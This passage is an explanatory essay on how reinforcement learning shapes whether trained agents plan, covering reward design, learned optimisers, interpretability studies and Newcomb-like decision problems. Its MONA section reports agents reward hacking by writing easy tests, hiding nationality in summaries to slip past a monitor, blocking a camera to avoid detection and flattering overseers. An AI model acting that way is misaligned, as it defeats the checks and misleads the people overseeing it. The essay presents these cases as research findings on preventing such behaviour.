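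They illustrate this with a four-step planning problem in which leaving certain states carries a 0.1 probability of disaster. From one starting state, the agent gives up a high reward because the route to it is riskier. From another, both routes are equally risky, so it takes the one with more reward. They also report that optimal policies in this framework keep many of the desirable properties they have with a single reward, which is not the case when an agent maximises one reward subject to limits on others.

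However, the second number hardly ever matters, because two real routes almost never have exactly the same risk. A delivery robot with these preferences would accept any delay to reduce its chance of an accident by one in a billion. Some algorithms for lexicographic objectives avoid this by allowing a small loss on the first priority to do better on the second. The designer then has to decide how much safety to give up, which is the kind of trade-off that strict priorities were meant to avoid.

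## Whether the training process or the trained agent weighs consequences

Once an engineer has written a reward that ranks the courier's policies correctly, she still has to get the courier to follow a good one. In reinforcement learning, she lets a system act, measures the return, and adjusts the system so that actions followed by high returns become more likely. The consequences of actions therefore shape the resulting policy. But the trained agent may or may not predict consequences when it follows that policy, and researchers disagree about how much trained agents weigh consequences themselves.

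### How a return changes a policy

The basic method, *policy gradient*, is simple enough to follow by hand. A network that chooses between two actions computes a score for each, called a *logit*. An action's probability is e raised to its logit, divided by the sum of that quantity for both actions. If both logits are 0, each action has probability 0.5.

Suppose the network takes action a instead of action b and gets a return of R. The algorithm REINFORCE then changes the two logits by

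Δz(a) = α · R · (1 − π(a)) and Δz(b) = −α · R · π(b),

where α is the step size. If α and R are both 1, the logit of a rises to 0.5 and that of b falls to −0.5. The probability of a is now 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. A return of 2 would have raised it to 0.88, a return of 0 would have left it at 0.5, and a return of −1 would have lowered it to 0.27. If the network takes a again and gets another return of 1, the probability rises to 0.82.

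Suppose the two actions are the courier's choices in a storm. Driving always returns 0.6, while flying returns 1 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0. A single successful flight raises the probability of flying to 0.73, a bigger change than a drive produces in the other direction, but successful flights are rare. On average, the first update moves the gap between the logits towards driving by 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. Over many small updates, the courier will learn to drive in almost every storm.

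The algorithm didn't need to be given the probability that a flight in a storm arrives, which is one in five. That probability affected the result only through the returns the flights earned. The trained courier doesn't need to know it either. She sees a storm, computes two logits and drives. If she gets the better aircraft after training has stopped, she keeps driving, like the earlier courier who followed a rule.

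Training of this kind weighs consequences without planning, because REINFORCE only measures what one action did and makes that action more or less likely.

### What the agent comes to want

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that an agent trained to maximise reward generally will not try to get reward. He calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it would reliably rather get reward without completing the task than complete the task without getting reward.

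In one of Turner's examples, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The button triggers an update that strengthens whatever computations led to the action. At that moment the robot's computations concern rubbish, bins and its own arm, so the update strengthens those. Later the robot learns what the button does. It could press the button itself, but that would only make it press the button more often in future. Its training has never strengthened the pursuit of such updates, so Turner sees no reason for the robot to start pursuing them.

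One objection is that training selects agents with high reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. Evolution selected humans for genetic fitness, but most people give little thought to how common their genes are.

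A more technical objection relies on proofs that certain algorithms find the policy with the highest return. One such algorithm, value iteration, keeps an estimate of the value of every state and repeatedly passes value back from each state to the states that lead to it. If taking a drug on the other side of the world had a huge reward, its value would eventually reach the agent's current state, and the agent would travel there to take it. Turner answers that these guarantees don't apply to real agents, which cannot try every action in every state and would soon die if they tried.

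Turner states some of the argument's limits. A note added in 2023 restricts it to model-free policy-gradient algorithms, which include REINFORCE. He accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent that searches for the actions with the highest expected reward, does pursue reward. He also concedes that training on many different tasks could favour thoughts about reward, because a thought such as "this will earn reward" helps with both solving mazes and writing sonnets, while skill at mazes helps only with mazes. He had not analysed language models, which learn from text before reinforcement learning begins. That gap has become important because a language model has already read about reward before it receives any, so an update could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start.

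Turner's argument concerns what an agent aims at. It is compatible with a great deal of planning, and part of it depends on planning. Turner says an intelligent robot would leave the button alone because it would predict that pressing the button would change its values and make it stop clearing up rubbish. This robot weighs consequences itself, but by a different standard from the one its trainers used.

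Bowling and colleagues draw a related distinction in their work on the reward hypothesis. They call a goal *subjective* if the agent itself holds the preferences and could compute the reward from what it observes, and *objective* if a designer holds the preferences and sends the agent a learning signal. Their theorem about Markov rewards covers both cases, but for objective goals it guarantees only that the signal can represent the designer's preferences. Whether the trained agent ends up with the same preferences, or with any, depends on the training.

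### Direct and amortised optimisation

Beren's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* distinguishes two ways of finding a good action. A *direct* optimiser works out its answer when the situation arises, as a chess program does when it builds a tree of possible moves and picks the best branch. An *amortised* optimiser learns a function from situations to answers in advance, then applies it. The policy-gradient courier is an amortised optimiser.

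The word "amortised" comes from spreading a fixed cost over many uses. Suppose planning a delivery takes 1,000 units of computation each morning, while training a habit takes a million units once and using it takes one unit each morning. After about 1,000 mornings, the habit has taken less computation in total. A company that answers millions of questions a day has an even stronger reason to do the work in advance.

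Direct and amortised optimisers fail differently. With enough time and a correct model, a direct optimiser can find an excellent action in an unfamiliar situation, and its behaviour may differ sharply from anything it did before. An amortised optimiser depends on how well its learned function generalises to new cases. More computation lets a direct optimiser search further, but it only helps an amortised one fit its training data better. A chess program that searches needs only the rules and a lot of computing power, while one that relies entirely on learned responses needs training on millions of games.

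Beren uses this distinction to explain when Turner's claim holds. Amortised agents repeat and extend behaviour that earned reward in the past, so they don't optimise reward when they act. A direct optimiser does, because it searches for actions with high reward.

In many systems, both the training process and the trained agent weigh consequences. The Go program AlphaGo uses a learned policy to suggest promising moves and a learned value function to judge positions, and it uses both to guide its search. People also seem to combine habit with planning. According to the psychological research that Beren summarises, they act mostly from habit when a task is familiar or they are distracted, and can plan when a task is new and they have energy to spare.

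Some agents are hard to classify. Suppose the courier has learned a table that gives driving in a storm a value of 0.6 and flying a value of 0.2, and she always picks the option with the larger value. She compares predicted returns but doesn't work out where they come from. Beren counts such agents as amortised. A footnote in another essay, *Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves*, describes them as optimising their own table rather than the true return. On either description, when the new aircraft arrives, the table still gives flying a value of 0.2, so she drives until further training changes that value.

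### The case for the optimiser

That essay, by DragonGod (2023), argues that, in general, the weighing of consequences happens mostly in the process that selects an agent. It contrasts *partial* optimisation, which an agent uses for particular tasks such as planning a trip, with *total* optimisation, in which every action follows from its expected effect on a fixed goal. A total optimiser who wanted only to save lives would eat, sleep and play only because these were the best available ways of saving more lives. DragonGod argues that no agent can be a total optimiser in a world as complicated as ours, but that evolution and gradient descent can come close, for three reasons.

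The training process often has more computing power and time to weigh consequences than the trained agent does. Developers often use orders of magnitude more computation to train a model than to run it, and they want models that need little computation to run. Evolution similarly draws on whole populations over many generations. A self-driving car has a fraction of a second to choose an action, while its developers can train it for months.

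Faster computers do little to weaken the third reason, which is that a selection process can use the actual results of an action instead of predicting them. If children wanted only to maximise their number of descendants, they would have to work out how a stubbed toe affects their chances of having children decades later. Instead, they avoid stubbing their toes because it hurts. Evolution produced this aversion without predicting anything, because creatures that didn't mind injuring themselves left fewer descendants. In chaotic systems, small errors grow so fast that no amount of computation gives a good long-range forecast, but the results can still be measured once they happen.

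DragonGod describes the essay as thinking out loud, and readers questioned its claim about where most of the "work" takes place. One objected that counting work favors wasteful processes. Another estimated evolution's work in bits, where each bit of selection halves the number of options. If half of all children die, selection contributes 1 bit per generation. Picking the best of 100 million sperm would add about 26.5 bits, and very unequal numbers of offspring perhaps 10. Even after doubling the total to cover anything missed, the commenter got only 75 bits per generation, which might be less than the information in one line of code, and a programmer can write a thousand lines in a day.

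The reply was that evolution applies a much better test, judging a whole organism in a complicated environment, and that no programmer can do 75 bits of selection in a day on brain designs. Refining these figures would not settle whether the training process or the trained agent weighs consequences, since bits of selection don't measure how an agent makes a particular decision.

Real consequences are also an advantage only when training can observe them. A firm that will build one dam can't build a thousand and keep the best. An optimiser learns that an action is disastrous only if that disaster, or a similar one, happens during training. When a project takes a year to succeed or fail, each measurement takes a year. In all these cases, the agent, its designers or the simulator they train it in has to predict the consequences. One commenter and DragonGod reached a compromise along these lines,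 in which a powerful AI system would use habits for most decisions, and explicit thought for new situations and for revising its habits.

Developments since 2023 have weakened the premise about computing power and time. Developers now sell *reasoning models*, language models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They also run models as agents that try something, read the result and revise their work over many steps. These systems can use far more computation on a hard question than a single pass through the network allows, and customers pay for this because the answers are better. Beren had already suggested that prompting a model to reason step by step draws out a basic ability to plan.

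Training runs still use much more computation than any one answer and measure results that the model can only estimate. The argument is therefore still a good explanation of why most behaviour is habitual, but it is now a poor reason to expect that a trained agent will lack the computation to plan when planning would help.

### When training produces a planner

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues ask when an optimiser will produce another optimiser. They define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching.

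"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls the training process the *base optimiser* and its criterion the *base objective*. If the trained network itself carries out a search, it is a *mesa-optimiser*, from a Greek word for "below", and the criterion it uses is its *mesa-objective*. Programmers choose the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever happened to perform well in training. In the paper's example, an agent learns to walk through mazes to doors that are always red. It may have learned to seek either doors or red things. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent that seeks red things will plan an efficient route to the furniture instead of a door.

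After training, the network's output no longer depends on the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues therefore agree with Turner that selecting an agent by a criterion doesn't install that criterion in the agent. They disagree with DragonGod about how much searching to expect from the agent.

Their main reason is that some environments are too varied for habits. They illustrate it with a simple model in which an environment contains N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. The base optimiser has P bits of selection to spend. It spends f(x) of them on producing an agent that can do x bits of searching for itself, and spreads the rest evenly over the N situations as ready-made habits. The agent can use all of its x bits in whichever situation it meets. The total for each situation is then

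(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that P is 1,000 and that finding an agent with x bits of search takes x² bits. This example shows how the best choice of x changes.

| Situations | Habits only | Best x | Bits from habits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 5 | 97.5 | 102.5 |
| 40 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| 100 | 10 | 31.6 | 0 | 31.6 |

With ten situations, the agent's own search contributes little to weighing consequences. With 40, it contributes more than half, and with 100 it contributes all of it. Tic-tac-toe is like the ten-situation case, because a few rules are enough for perfect play. Chess is more like the 100-situation case, and the strongest chess programs use search.

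Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model rests on questionable assumptions. The most doubtful is that no two situations have anything in common. "Drive in a storm" is a good habit in thousands of different storms, so an agent may need only a few habits even in an environment with countless situations. The model also doesn't cover whether training will find an agent that searches, even if such an agent would do best.

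Whether a trained agent weighs consequences itself depends partly on the training method. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, and half of a search procedure may be useless. If every path to a network that searches passes through worse networks, training may never produce one. A preference for simple networks makes search more likely. Listing the turns through one very long maze takes many words, but a general method for solving mazes is short. Training that strongly favours short descriptions could therefore produce a network that searches, even if it only ever sees one maze. A penalty on running time should discourage search, since habits are faster. The ability to store intermediate results gives a network more room to search.

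These considerations bear on the common argument that training future systems on long tasks scored by results will select agents that plan. Length alone isn't enough, because a courier who drives the same forty-turn route every day can memorise it, however late the reward comes. But long tasks tend to branch. If each of ten decisions has two options, there are 1,024 possible sequences, and an early mistake changes what the later decisions should be. When tasks also differ every time, past results are little help in choosing a sequence, and an agent that can predict the effects of its choices has an advantage. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect planning from agents trained on long and varied tasks, especially if their networks have enough memory and computing time, but less reason to expect them to plan about everything.

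### Evidence from inside trained networks

Habits can produce the same moves as planning, so researchers have looked inside networks for representations of future actions and changed them to see whether behaviour changes too.

The clearest case comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make a level impossible to finish. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning to train a network on Sokoban, without giving it a model of the game or a search procedure. The network solved more levels with extra time to compute before its first move, as one would expect of a planner.

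In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined a network of the same design using *linear probes*, very simple models trained to predict a quantity from a network's internal activity. The probes could predict which squares the player would later step onto and which way it would push the boxes. When the researchers changed the activity to represent a different route, the agent tended to follow that route. The internal plans also appeared during training at about the same time as the agent's ability to benefit from extra computing time.

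Another study of such a network, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* by Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), found that the network sometimes paces in circles before difficult moves, which gives it more time to compute. The network has 1.29 million parameters, far fewer than a typical language model.

These results show that model-free reinforcement learning can produce an agent that plans, but not how often this happens. Short-sighted moves have unusually severe consequences in Sokoban, and the network's design suits planning because it runs the same layers several times before each move.

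The chess program Leela Chess Zero is a harder test because its policy network has no loops, so all its computation happens in one pass. Beren had suggested that powerful internal search would be difficult for such networks. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela without its usual search program. In positions where the network identified a single best line of play, a simple probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy. Disrupting activity at the squares involved in future moves impaired the network's choice of its current move unusually severely.

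The network looks ahead in at least some positions, but it could do so by representing one good continuation, and the experiments don't establish that it compares several. Its training also relied on games in which a separate search program chose the moves. It may have learned a compressed version of what that program does, in which habits and planning are hard to distinguish.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the internal activity of Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for the word "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line, which it ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. They then used the same method to insert a chosen word in 25 poems, and the model ended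 the line with that word in 70 per cent of cases.

This shows that the model chooses a rhyme word and then writes the line towards it. A model that picked each word only to fit the previous ones would not respond this way. But the plan covers only one line of verse, and its result is text, not a change in the world. The model's training data also contained a great many rhymes, so the choice of rhyme word may be a habit, even though the rest of the line follows from it.

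Together, the three cases show that trained agents can do some of the weighing themselves. But none of them shows a network comparing the long-term effects of everything it does, as a total optimiser in DragonGod's sense would.

### Changing what actions do

A different approach tests a system from outside by changing the effects of its actions. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) count a system as an agent if it would adopt a different policy in response to such a change. A rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent by this test, because it wouldn't change its shape if somebody widened the pipe.

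Their basic example is a mouse on an icy strip of three squares. It starts in the middle and chooses to go left or right. It ends up where it intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. If the probability that the cheese is on the right drops to 0.1, a mouse that learns about the change will start choosing left. It will also switch to left if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way.

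If both things change at once, going right is best again, with the same probability of 0.7. An experimenter who only ever changed both together would wrongly conclude that the mouse didn't respond. Kenton and colleagues therefore vary one mechanism at a time, and turn this method into an algorithm for identifying which parts of a system make decisions and what those decisions are for.

Kenton and colleagues conclude from this test that the training process in reinforcement learning, including policy-gradient training, counts as an agent. The learned policy generally does not, because it stays fixed after training. A thermostat fails the test for the same reason. If somebody rewired the heater to cool the room, an existing thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. The thermostat together with its design process passes, because its designers would have built it differently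 if they had known about the rewiring.

The words "in general" matter here because a policy covers responses to new information. A courier with fixed weights may read a notice about the new aircraft and start flying through storms without changing her policy. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents partly because they will usually adapt when told about a change in ordinary words. A language model with fixed weights can also meet that standard. If a user tells it that a command that used to copy files now deletes them, and it stops using the command, it has adapted to a change in what its actions do.

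Even so, passing once is weak evidence of planning. Training may have taught the model to avoid commands described as dangerous, in which case it would avoid this one out of habit. The test is more informative when the change is unfamiliar and the right response isn't obvious from the wording. A planner with an accurate description should find the right response, while a system running on habits will find it only if those habits happen to cover the new case.

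The answer also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. In *actor-critic* learning, the critic predicts the reward of each action, and the actor picks the action with the best prediction. The critic responds to changes in how actions affect the world, while the actor responds only to the critic. Kenton and colleagues show that the two components jointly steer events towards reward. An analyst who treats the critic as the only agent could miss this and wrongly conclude that the system has no incentive to influence the world, since the critic's only objective is accurate prediction.

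They find a similar problem in a proposal for safer recommendation systems. The proposal rewards a system for the clicks a model of the user predicts, instead of the user's actual clicks, so that the system gains nothing by changing the user's opinions. But engineers usually build such a model from records of how people behaved after seeing earlier recommendations. If people reacted differently to recommendations, the records would change, then the model, and then the policy. So the system would still adapt to its influence on people, through a route the original diagram didn't show.

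In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) measure how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue a given goal. They estimate those abilities from parts of a task and compare the estimate with performance on the whole task. Most of the models they tested did not fully use their abilities, and encouraging prompts made only a moderate difference. The measure separates a lack of effort from a lack of skill, but a model could score well through either habit or planning.

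### Foresight from an overseer

If training can produce agents that pursue long-term results in unwanted ways, one response is to stop the optimiser from measuring long-term results. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose such a method in *MONA*, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action according to the immediate reward plus the rewards that follow. MONA uses only

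r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a),

where r^I is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s, and r^A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The optimiser ignores everything that happens after the step. For the courier, the policy-gradient update would look the same as before, but R would no longer include whether the parcel arrived. A dispatcher would score the choice of vehicle when the courier made it.

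The aim is to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high return through an unwanted strategy that takes at least two coordinated steps. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings.

In the first experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned one reward for writing valid, correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem well, and another for writing code that passed them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, followed by poor code that passed them. Its measured return was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. Under MONA, its measured return was lower and its code was better. Both versions had the same rewards at each step, but MONA didn't let the reward for the code influence how the model wrote the tests.

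In the second setting, a language model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the sign of the applicant's cash flow gave the right answer 70 per cent of the time, and nationality gave it every time. A monitor penalised mentions of nationality. The ordinary model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, the ordinary model's performance dropped sharply. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality, and the same change had no effect on it.

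The third setting was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. Pushing a box into the hole earned 1 point, each step subtracted 0.01, and the episode ended when the camera detected a box going in. An agent could earn more by using one box to block the camera and then pushing both into the hole. If pushing in one box takes 10 steps and blocking the camera to push in both takes 30, the agent earns 0.90 for the first and 1.70 for the second. An agent trained to look far enough ahead learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent did not. As the researchers added noise to the approval signal, the agent had to look further ahead to complete the task. But even with a lot of noise, it completed the task without blocking the camera at a range of horizons.

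The method fails if the overseer's approval depends on what the action leads to. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers scored each summary by whether a second model, with fixed weights, made the right decision after reading it. The first model soon learned to convey nationality to the second. As with the recommendation system, consequences were again influencing training. The overseer must judge whether a plan looks good without checking how it turned out.

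Kenton and colleagues' test shows that MONA moves much of the weighing of consequences into the overseer's predictions. Suppose the aircraft improves and the engineer retrains the courier. Under ordinary training, more flights arrive, so the courier learns to fly through storms whether or not anybody has noticed the improvement. Under MONA, she learns to do so only if the dispatcher knows about the improvement and has started to approve of flying.

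MONA gives up the advantage DragonGod identified, that a selection process can use results nobody could have predicted. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. In its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved of the move, so MONA would have had little chance of finding it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, because they think better monitoring is enough for those. They present it as an option for systems whose strategies people can no longer understand.

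Under MONA's objective, an agent provably has no incentive at a given step to control later states or rewards. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current action. For example, a model that earns approval for agreeable answers may learn to flatter, since that takes only one step. The proof covers only the incentives that training creates. A network trained one step at a time can still follow a policy that works over many steps, just as a language model trained to predict one word at a time can produce coherent paragraphs. If such a model has picked up long-term aims elsewhere, for instance from training meant to give it a particular character, it may pursue them under MONA too.

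## Agents that model themselves

An agent that plans needs an estimate of the outcome map, and that map partly describes the agent itself. When the agent plans several steps ahead, the outcome depends on its own later choices. It may also depend on how people and other machines respond to what kind of agent it is. To predict these choices and responses, the agent needs a *self-model*, a representation of its own policy or of the process that shapes it.

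Suppose the courier can drive a parcel all the way, which is worth 0.6, or take it to an airfield first. The chance of a storm is 0.6. In clear weather she flies from the airfield and arrives on time, which is worth 1. In a storm she can drive on from there and arrive very late, which is worth 0.5, or fly, which is worth 0.2. The plan "go to the airfield, and drive on if there is a storm" is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. But if training has left her with a habit of flying from every airfield she reaches, going there is worth only 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52, and she should drive all the way. She gets the 0.7 only if she carries out the plan, so she has to predict her own behaviour before she can compare her options.

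### A predictor that reads the policy

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent faces two boxes. A transparent box always holds $1,000. A predictor has put either $1,000,000 or nothing in an opaque box. The agent can take only the opaque box or both boxes.

In the version used here, the predictor knows the agent's policy, which takes one box with probability p. The predictor draws a guess with the same probabilities, and fills the opaque box if the guess is "one box". The agent then makes its own, separate draw. The opaque box therefore holds the million with probability p, and the policy is worth

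V = 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p).

| p | Average from taking one box | Average from taking both | Value of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 500,000 | 501,000 | 500,500 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 | 1,000,000 |

In every row, taking both boxes earns 1,000 more than taking one. But the policy's value rises with p. An agent that ranks acts holds p fixed and takes both boxes, while an agent that ranks policies compares the rows, chooses p = 1 and takes one box.

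In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues use a version of Newcomb's problem with smaller prizes. They point out that in most versions the predictor predicts the action itself, with some fixed accuracy, and the agent cannot randomise unpredictably. An ordinary model of reinforcement learning can represent that case. They think a predictor that reads the policy is more realistic for AI systems, because a program can make pseudo-random choices while its source code reveals the probabilities.

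As in the counterfactual mugging, the environment reacts to the policy itself, so randomising can be strictly best. In Death in Damascus, the agent chooses between staying in Damascus and fleeing to Aleppo, and dies if Death goes to the same city. Death draws its destination from the agent's policy. If survival is worth 10 and death is worth 0, always staying and always fleeing are both worth 0, while choosing each city with probability 0.5 is worth 5. The agent has to toss its coin after Death has read the policy. If it tosses first and Death reads the policy chosen by the toss, the agent always dies.

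If the environment can read an agent's policy, a utility over outcomes can also produce rankings of policies that it otherwise could not. The courier's employer wanted her to use the same vehicle in all weathers. Suppose an auditor reads her policy and pays a bonus for air/air and road/road, but not for air/road or road/air. A utility of 1 for the bonus and 0 for no bonus gives exactly the employer's ranking. Without the auditor, no outcome utility could do this, because a coin toss between air/air and road/road produces the same lottery over outcomes as a toss between the other two policies. The auditor makes the lotteries different, since only the first toss leads to a bonus. In principle, an auditor could reproduce any policy utility U with values between 0 and 1 by paying the bonus with probability U(π).

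The bonus could even depend on what the courier would do in a storm that never happens. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) study environments like this, which simulate the agent and respond to its hypothetical behaviour. They argue that an agent must reflect on itself to do well on average across many such environments, and propose measuring this ability by testing agents in a set of them.

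### Reinforcing acts and selecting policies

Training can also rank either acts or policies. Suppose the policy-gradient algorithm REINFORCE trains an agent on Newcomb's problem, with returns in thousands of dollars and a step size of 1. The agent starts from p = 0.5, so it takes each action half the time. Taking one box returns 500 on average and taking both returns 501. The first update therefore changes the one-box logit minus the two-box logit by 0.5 × 500 − 0.5 × 501 = −0.5 on average. The agent drifts towards taking both boxes, as it does for every p strictly between 0 and 1. A single update can be about 2,000 times as large as this average, so the drift is visible only with tiny steps and many trials.

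V rises with p at a rate of 999,000, the sum of two effects. As p rises, the agent gives up the transparent box more often, which contributes −1,000, and the predictor fills the opaque box more often, which contributes +1,000,000. The update compares the returns of sampled actions, so it captures only the first effect. It misses the second because the million appears equally often in one-box and two-box trials, and so only adds noise to the comparison.

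Suppose an engineer runs many copies of two policies, with p = 0.5 and p = 0.6, and keeps the one that earns more. The policies earn 500,500 and 600,400 on average, so she keeps the second. If she repeats this with small variations on the winner, p moves towards 1. Only the optimiser has changed from the earlier case, not the environment or the payoffs.

This works only if each policy faces a predictor that reads that policy. If the predictor knows only the population's average policy, every copy has the same chance of finding the million, and the copies that take both boxes more often earn slightly more. Selection then favours taking both, although a population of one-boxers would be far richer.

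An early experiment, *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), ran unmodified learning algorithms on versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. The algorithms learned the actions with the highest expected utility in those set-ups, and those actions depended heavily on how the experimenters gave out rewards. Other researchers have studied learners that attach values directly to policies. According to Bell and colleagues, such learners usually converge to the best of the policies they consider.

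A learner could also estimate the return as a function of the whole policy, which would let it compare policies it has not tried. Bell and colleagues say this avoids the problem in principle, but they are unsure how practical it is. More recently, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites their results as a reason to evaluate policies directly. It describes a small working agent that handles simple Newcomb-like problems by planning for the worst expected return consistent with its uncertainty.

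### Which policies a learner can settle on

Environments that react to policies also exist outside thought experiments. Suppose a self-driving car chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers can't tell which style it is using, so the careful days will probably look better, with fewer accidents and only slightly longer journeys. But once people know that a type of car is always careful, they cut in front of it more often. Bell and colleagues cite reports that human drivers already bully cautious self-driving cars. A policy of always driving carefully may therefore do worse than the random trial suggested.

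*Value-based* learners estimate the expected return of each action in each state and mostly take the action with the highest estimate. The central idea in analyzing them is *ratifiability*, which means that every action a policy sometimes takes is a best action, given that the agent follows that policy. In Newcomb's problem, always taking both boxes is ratifiable, because taking both is the better action for an agent with that policy. Always taking one box is not ratifiable, because an agent with that policy would get 1,000 more by taking both.

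Bell and colleagues prove that a value-based learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy, if its estimates become accurate and it eventually takes only the actions with the highest estimates. If the policy converged while some other action was better, the estimates would eventually reflect this and the learner would switch. In their version of Newcomb's problem, a learner that keeps exploring can settle only on taking both boxes, which earns 5, although always taking one box would earn 10.

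The theorem can constrain a learner less once it stops exploring, because its estimates then have to be accurate only for actions it keeps taking. A learner that always takes one box, for example, may never find out that taking both would pay more. For such learners, the theorem requires only that all the actions the policy takes have equal value, and any policy that never randomises meets this condition trivially.

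Some optimal policies fail even the weaker condition. In one of their examples, an action a₁ always pays 1 more than a₂, but both pay 100(p − 0.5)² less when the agent takes a₁ with probability p. The best policy has p = 0.505 and is worth about 0.5. Because a₁ still pays more than a₂ at that point, the learner takes it more often. The only policy that is ratifiable in the strong sense always takes a₁ and is worth −24.

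An agent can also have more than one ratifiable policy. Suppose it plays a game against an opponent who uses the same policy, and each player earns 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and 0 if they differ. Always choosing a is ratifiable and earns 2. Always choosing b is also ratifiable but earns only 1, and choosing a with probability 1/3 is ratifiable but earns only 2/3 on average.

A ratifiable policy always exists if the environment responds smoothly to small changes in the policy, but a learner may never converge to one. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to go to each city with equal probability. An *ε-greedy* learner, which takes the action with the highest estimate except for occasional exploration, never mixes evenly, so it keeps switching between cities. *Softmax* learners, which choose actions with higher estimates more often, can mix evenly. In simulations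 of a version where the only ratifiable policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, they reliably converged to it if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues construct a three-action problem where softmax learners almost surely never converge. They suspect the same is true of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the agent's policy, if a loss is ten times as large as a win. They have simulations of this but no proof.

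Bell and colleagues leave policy-gradient methods for later work, though the calculation for REINFORCE shows that those methods can have the same weakness. They expect most real environments to react only partly to policies. What happens on the road, for example, depends mainly on what a self-driving car does, so ordinary learning may still work well there most of the time.

### The overseer's decision theory

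Philosophers disagree about what a rational agent should do in Newcomb's problem. *Causal decision theory* values an act by what it would cause, and recommends taking both boxes because the act cannot change what is already in them. *Evidential decision theory* values an act by what the agent should expect on learning that it has performed the act, and recommends taking one box. If the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, an agent that learns it has taken one box should expect 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000, while an agent that learns it has taken both should expect 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 101,000.

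In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) asks which decision theory describes an agent that tries to maximise a score from an overseer. The overseer scores each act by estimating how much utility the act achieved for the system's designer. A decision theory can therefore appear in two places, the agent and the overseer's scoring formula.

If the overseer sees how much money the agent received, it learns nothing more from the agent's act, so the causal and evidential formulas give the same score. The agent is then in effect maximising money, and its own decision theory determines how it acts.

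If the overseer sees only the agent's act, the overseer's decision theory determines the agent's choice. This could happen if, for example, someone secretly invests the money in whatever the designer values, so that nobody observes the amount. An evidential overseer scores taking one box at 900,000 and taking both at 101,000. Even a causal agent then takes one box, because its act causes the score. A causal overseer who thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty scores taking one box at 500,000 and taking both at 501,000, so even an evidential agent takes both.

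Causal decision theorists agree that once the agent has taken one box, the best estimate of its winnings is 900,000. They only deny that the agent should have used this estimate to choose. But an agent that seeks approval chooses the action it expects the overseer to score highest. An overseer who favors causal decision theory must therefore either give scores she believes are inaccurate or accept an agent that takes one box.

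The dispatcher who approved the courier's choice of vehicle before the parcel arrived, as in the MONA method, was an overseer who judged the act without seeing its results. Oesterheld recommends this arrangement to designers who want the overseer to settle questions of decision theory, but warns that less accurate scores may slow learning. If the overseer uses both the act and its results, designers need to make sure that the overseer's and the agent's decision theories are both the ones they want.

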